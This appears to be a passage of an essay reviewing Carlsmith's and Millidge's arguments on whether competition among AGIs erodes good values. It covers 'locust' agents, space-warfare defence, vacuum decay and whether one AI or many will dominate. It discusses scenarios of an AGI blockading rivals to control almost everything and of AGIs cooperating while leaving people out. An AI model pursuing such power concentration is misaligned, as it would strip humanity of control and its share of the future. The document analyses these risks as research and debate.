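Carlsmith thought it very likely that people will be unable to compete with AGIs at almost any work. He doubted that demand for human priests or poets would change this, because the customers would also need something to pay with. Keeping human labor important would therefore require severe limits on competition, and he did not think that was the right path in the long run.

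But values can survive even if the people who hold them do none of the work. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, as when people work to support themselves, but AGIs could separate them. Everyone might have an AI assistant that earned money and fought off threats as well as any rival, then gave its owner the proceeds to enjoy. Carlsmith found this scenario strange and was not sure that values and abilities can be separated so neatly, but he used it to isolate the problem that would remain even then.

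An "alignment tax" is the disadvantage that comes from making an AI do what people want. Part of it is technical, since training an AI to improve people's lives may be harder than training it to attract clicks, which are easy to count. Solving alignment would remove that part, but not the part that comes from the goals themselves, because an AGI that reliably refuses to lie still has fewer options than one that lies.

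### Waste that every competitor dislikes

Carlsmith then separated two problems that he thought Alexander's essay on Moloch had merged. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would have been under an agreement they could have made. Arms races are an example, and so is Hanson's race to settle the stars if the settlers want anything besides speed.

Suppose two groups of colonists each reach 50 galaxies, and each burns 90% of every galaxy to get to the next one sooner. Each group is left with the resources of five galaxies. If both slowed down equally, each would still reach about half the galaxies and could use nearly everything in them. Both groups want to agree to this, so they only need a way to trust each other.

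No competitor wants the waste that competition causes, but coordinating to avoid it can be very hard, as Fearon's work on war shows. Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would help.

### Why locusts would refuse a bargain

The other problem is that the strategy-stealing assumption fails when some agents have an advantage that good agents cannot copy without giving up what they care about. Carlsmith's main example was "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible.

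An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can would compete as hard as anyone for galaxies, but it would not want to burn them, because it would have nothing left to make into paperclips. It would therefore welcome a treaty to slow down. Locusts would not, because they want to burn the galaxies and have no later use for the resources a treaty would save. A treaty to limit weapons fails for the same reason if locusts are content to spend everything on weapons. One-sided restraint would not help either, since an agent that always cheats will not reward it.

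Shulman's patient colonists could burn resources as heavily as the locusts while the race lasted. This would protect their share of the galaxies but use up most of the resources in them. In the example above, they would still hold 50 galaxies, but with only five galaxies' worth of resources left to use.

The size of the problem depends on how much speed the burning buys. Nothing can travel faster than light, so colonists who already travel at a fraction *β* of light speed can fall behind by at most

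*d* × (1 − *β*)

while their fastest possible rivals cover a distance *d*. Over 10 billion light years, colonists at 99% of light speed could fall 100 million light years behind. At 99.9999%, they could fall only 10,000 light years behind. If colonists can reach such speeds without burning much, locusts gain little from burning more.

The argument applies most strictly to locusts, agents that value rapid consumption for its own sake. An agent that wanted to maximize its total consumption would lose something in a destructive war, and might accept a border to avoid one. Carlsmith admitted that he had chosen an unusually difficult opponent, and that competition might never produce it. But he expected milder versions to have some of the same advantage. If agents do slightly better when they start to value power for its own sake, selection could gradually move a population toward locusts.

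### Other disadvantages of good values

Carlsmith listed several more ways good agents could be at a disadvantage. Some would refuse on principle to lie, cheat or steal, and would forgo whatever they might have gained by doing so. A listener pointed out that agents with bad goals may have scruples too. Carlsmith agreed that the disadvantage depends on whom the good agents face, but said it would be surprising if no rival had an advantage over them.

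A harder case is a strategy that works well because it causes harm, such as exploiting workers or ruling through terror. An agent that wants to prevent suffering cannot copy such a strategy without loss, even if it makes up for the harm later, because the suffering counts against its own goal. People sometimes answer that free societies have outperformed dictatorships, but Carlsmith thought a century or so of human history was a small sample of the possible political systems, especially for a world of AGIs. Dafoe's explanation that states grew stronger in that century by having educated and free citizens supports this caution.

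Like Christiano, Carlsmith listed the need to protect fragile human beings. He also listed the work of preventing value drift, which careless agents can skip.

Unequal persuasion could matter even if all groups grow equally fast. Suppose that each year 2% of the AGIs with good values adopt a simpler ideology that spreads more easily, and 1% of those with the ideology return to good values. The share with good values then approaches one third, whatever it was at first. If it starts at 90%, it falls to about 46% in 50 years. The first worked example instead assumed that no AGIs changed sides.

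Less cautious agents could gain as well. Some would adopt a cruel but effective method that they would reject if they stopped to think about it. In a comment on the talk, a reader added that a race to launch space probes would penalize anyone who wanted to reflect first. A group that thought for 1,000 years before launching would lose almost nothing if a distant galaxy were still empty when its probes arrived. But if rivals with equally fast probes had launched at once, they would have had 1,000 years to settle there and prepare their defenses.

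### What it would take to keep locusts out

Since no bargain would stop locusts, Carlsmith thought people would have to prevent anyone from creating them, or keep them too weak to matter. That could mean banning certain kinds of minds and enforcing limits on reproduction, space settlement, military power or technical progress. He found this frightening, and compared it to Cronus in Greek myth, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. But people might want similar controls for other reasons, such as stopping sadists or keeping anyone from building a weapon that could destroy everything.

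Such controls may not be possible. The enforcers would need to foresee internal conflicts and outside shocks, and to keep their values from drifting without freezing them. Selection also acts on individuals, organizations and ideas at once, so a law that stopped minds from multiplying too fast might still let an aggressive ideology spread among existing minds.

Carlsmith also warned against judging control by its best version. An attempt at control could end in totalitarian rule, or in a stagnant world where those in charge suppress all newcomers, as guilds and monopolies often have. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of a future worth 100, a 30% chance of stagnation worth 20, and a 20% chance of a tyranny worth −50, which is worse than no future at all. The attempt is worth 46 on average, so unrestrained competition would be better if its outcome were worth 60.

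One listener suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the task would be much easier if the list of dangerous values turned out to be short. Another listener asked what would happen if a civilization that had restrained itself met aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the restrained civilization would probably lose or have to join an arms race, but guessed that life is so rare that there are no aliens within reach.

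### How bad a world of locusts would be

Carlsmith left open the possibility that the locusts' world would have some value. Locusts that had to build spaceships and outwit intelligent rivals would need to be extremely intelligent, and would keep learning. He came to regret the name "locusts" because it suggests pests. A listener replied that a superintelligence might release a mindless replicator in each galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but expected simple replicators to do badly against opponents that could solve new problems.

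Whether something valuable would survive depends on how closely it is connected to success. If every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, the locusts would be conscious too. Carlsmith was less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He doubted that beauty is just good function, as some people think it is in a gazelle, because missiles also function well and he did not find them very beautiful. Cooperation helps agents succeed, so something like love might survive among equals, but there is much less reason to expect kindness to the weak to survive.

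A world of competing locusts might also be more varied than people expect, because the locusts might keep changing their strategies and form something like an ecosystem. Much of the horror of a universe of paperclips comes from its sameness. Carlsmith also denied that competitiveness is a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so there may be no final winner. He thought people might have mixed feelings about such a world, as they do about nature today.

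These are reasons for uncertainty more than for comfort. Locusts would still fight wars, and their strategies could involve a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith concluded that totally unrestrained competition could plausibly be too bad to accept, and that the best futures would require considerable limits on locusts despite the dangers of control.

### Whether settlers could defend themselves

Much of this danger disappears if settlers can defend what they have with few resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80% and estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that targets in space are far away and take a long time to reach, so those who arrive first could protect themselves with a small part of their resources unless an attacker used far more.

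The estimate depends on two further assumptions. Locusts must take everything if attack is easier, and nothing if defense is easier. The expected loss is

0.2 × (loss if attack is easier) + 0.8 × (loss if defense is easier).

| Loss if attack is easier | Loss if defense is easier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 28% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% |

The loss under easy defense is the weak point, because easy defense would also let the locusts keep every galaxy they reached first. If they reached half of the galaxies first, the expected loss would be 60%. Another commenter noted that easy defense would also protect a society that tortured its inhabitants, since no outsider could rescue them by force.

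There are physical reasons to think that defense has the advantage. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, an invading ship has to slow down at its destination, where it cannot count on friendly equipment to help it. It must carry fuel for braking, and something has to accelerate that fuel at the start of the journey. For a rocket traveling at a fraction *β* of light speed whose exhaust leaves at a fraction *u* of light speed, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterward is

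((1 + *β*) / (1 − *β*))^(1/(2*u*)).

At half the speed of light, with exhaust at a tenth of light speed, each ton that arrives requires 243 tons at launch. Peaceful colonists have the same problem, but they do not arrive to face an enemy with the industry of a whole galaxy. A missile needs far less fuel because it does not have to slow down, but it can only destroy things, which is of limited use to an attacker that wants to take them.

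The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that war between galaxies would mostly favor defenders. Advanced civilizations could live in billions of moving habitats, which are hard to hit, and could detect attackers from far away. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique, raises nine objections to his physics. One of the most serious is that laser beams spread. A beam's width at a distance is roughly its wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the laser. An infrared laser one kilometer wide, fired from 2.5 million light years away, would make a spot more than 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This undermines a step in Millidge's argument but may help his conclusion, because the attacker has to fire across that distance.

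The commenter who gave the 80% figure also saw weaknesses. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge attacks, so settlers would have to use less efficient ones to be safe. Attackers might also be able to set off a chain reaction such as vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state, in which case a small region that changed to a more stable one would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

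The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger this. *Destroying the universe* estimates about 25%, based on a 10% chance that one known type of instability would make it possible and a 16% chance that another would (1 − 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 24%). The essay argues that triggering it is very unlikely with only the solar system's resources, but concludes that completely unregulated settlement of space would be unwise, because any one advanced civilization could ruin the future for most of the others.

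Locusts have little reason to destroy resources they could consume, but a commenter suggested that an agent that wanted to use its resources quickly might start the decay inside its own territory. The territory would then be worth less to slower rivals, who might not bother to fight for it. Distance and mobile habitats don't protect against an agent willing to start the decay, so the 20% estimate leaves out a danger that would remain even if defense were otherwise easy.

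### One AI or many

In an essay of 2026, Millidge asked whether the world is heading for one dominant AI or for many, and judged many to be somewhat more likely. A leader can pull away only if it improves much faster than its rivals can catch up. If its abilities double every *D* months and it is *L* months ahead, its advantage is

2^(*L*/*D*).

A six-month lead makes an AGI 64 times as capable as its rivals if abilities double every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if they double once a year. Millidge expected slower doubling because further gains seem to take more and more effort, training a new model takes months, and building new chips and power plants takes even longer.

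Even a clear leader might not win. An AGI four times as strong as each of ten rivals can defeat any one of them, but not all ten together. Millidge compared this to strategy games such as Civilization, where a large empire grows faster than a small one and should eventually control the map. When people play one another, however, the weaker players anticipate this and unite against the leader.

He saw three advantages in a world of many AIs. First, developers could learn from their mistakes, whereas the makers of a single dominant AI would have only one chance. Almost nobody had predicted today's language models, and he thought alignment researchers in 2015 would have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen a similar system. Second, developers would have less reason to race and neglect safety, since coming second would mean losing some sales rather than everything. Third, a few misaligned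 AIs would not be a catastrophe if the others could contain them, as societies contain criminals.

These advantages concern errors and takeover, so they do not answer the objection from selection. Millidge acknowledged that competition might make AIs less aligned over time or replace them with others that spend nothing on people. He also pointed out that safety goals conflict, because good security that prevents a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals also prevents an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones.

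Expansion into space could also concentrate power in a single AGI again. If defense is easy, whoever settles a region first keeps it, so an AGI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could eventually own almost everything. It would need to maintain this blockade until its own colonies were secure, which could take thousands or even millions of years. Millidge suggested that AGIs of similar strength might instead agree to divide the universe according to their power on Earth. Such an agreement could end the race, but people would get only a share that matched their power when it was made.

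### Whether competition would produce familiar values

Millidge had addressed selection more directly in a December 2025 talk in San Diego, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He doubted that Malthusian competition destroys all values, because it produced human values. Affection helps people find allies, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Other animals have similar drives. Millidge thought surplus resources mostly let values drift at random, often toward things people do not want, whereas Alexander had treated surplus as protecting what people value.

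He also disputed the idea that competition ends with one type replacing all the others. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common because others specialize in exploiting or resisting it. In the first worked example, the ruthless AGIs, which reinvested everything, always grew by 10% a year and the others by 8%. Suppose instead that the ruthless AGIs grow by 12% when they are rare, but lose one percentage point of growth for every 10% of total wealth they hold. Their growth falls to 8% when they hold 40% of the wealth, and the two groups then coexist indefinitely.

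This is a serious objection to the claim that the fastest growers must take over. But it only explains why there would be variety, and doesn't guarantee that any surviving type would be friendly or conscious.

Millidge listed conditions under which competition favors cooperative values. Agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memories of how others have behaved. Suppose an honest deal earns each side 3. A cheat earns 5 once, but only 1 in each later round because nobody trusts it again. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, honesty pays at least as well when

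3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least one half. Like Hall, Millidge thought that long lives and good memories might make AGIs better at this than people.

His last condition was limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every consequence of stealing. An AGI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it might not need such a rule. It might cooperate just as often, or even always, but only because it had calculated that it should. AGIs that could read one another's minds would not need trust either. Millidge therefore allowed that the abilities that make AGIs good at cooperating could leave them with little that people would recognize as values.

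Readers pressed this point in the comments on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of the talk. One argued that even agents far less capable than a superintelligence drop rules that have stopped being useful. Children learn to ask their parents for rides, and stop soon after they no longer need them. Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will turn on an ally when it no longer does, so their cooperation is not friendship, even if it looks like friendship for years. The reader wanted real friendship to exist in the distant future, and competition among clever strategists gives no reason to expect it.

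The same reader compared Millidge's argument to an older claim that an AI designed to find short descriptions of its data would make art and do science. Both activities would help it more than doing nothing, but it could do far better by producing endless trivial data whose pattern it already knew. Similarly, affection may have been a good way for humans to form alliances without being the best way for AGIs, which can copy themselves or merge.

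Another reader accepted that AGIs might develop something like trust and play, but saw no reason why these should include people, or even machines that can feel anything. The reader argued that companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would still be dead. Someone else pointed out that humans cooperate well with one another but have treated other species badly. Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce good values, and that cooperation among AGIs might leave people out.

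He suggested aligning as many AIs as possible, making sure their values overlap in ways that suit people, and connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in an economy of AGIs. One reader thought people would be dead before cooperation became established, because fast, selfish replicators would exploit human trust first.

Merging offers another possibility. Millidge imagined minds combining into much larger ones whose goals would reflect those of their members. A reader explained how such a bargain could work. If a mind that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1%, they can form a single mind with the goal

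*U* = 0.99 × *U*(paperclips) + 0.01 × *U*(staples).

Both minds could gain by no longer having to compete. The smaller mind's 1% weight would also be safe from further competition, provided nobody could change the weights later. Human values could get a permanent weight in the same way, but people would have to make the bargain while they still had something to offer.
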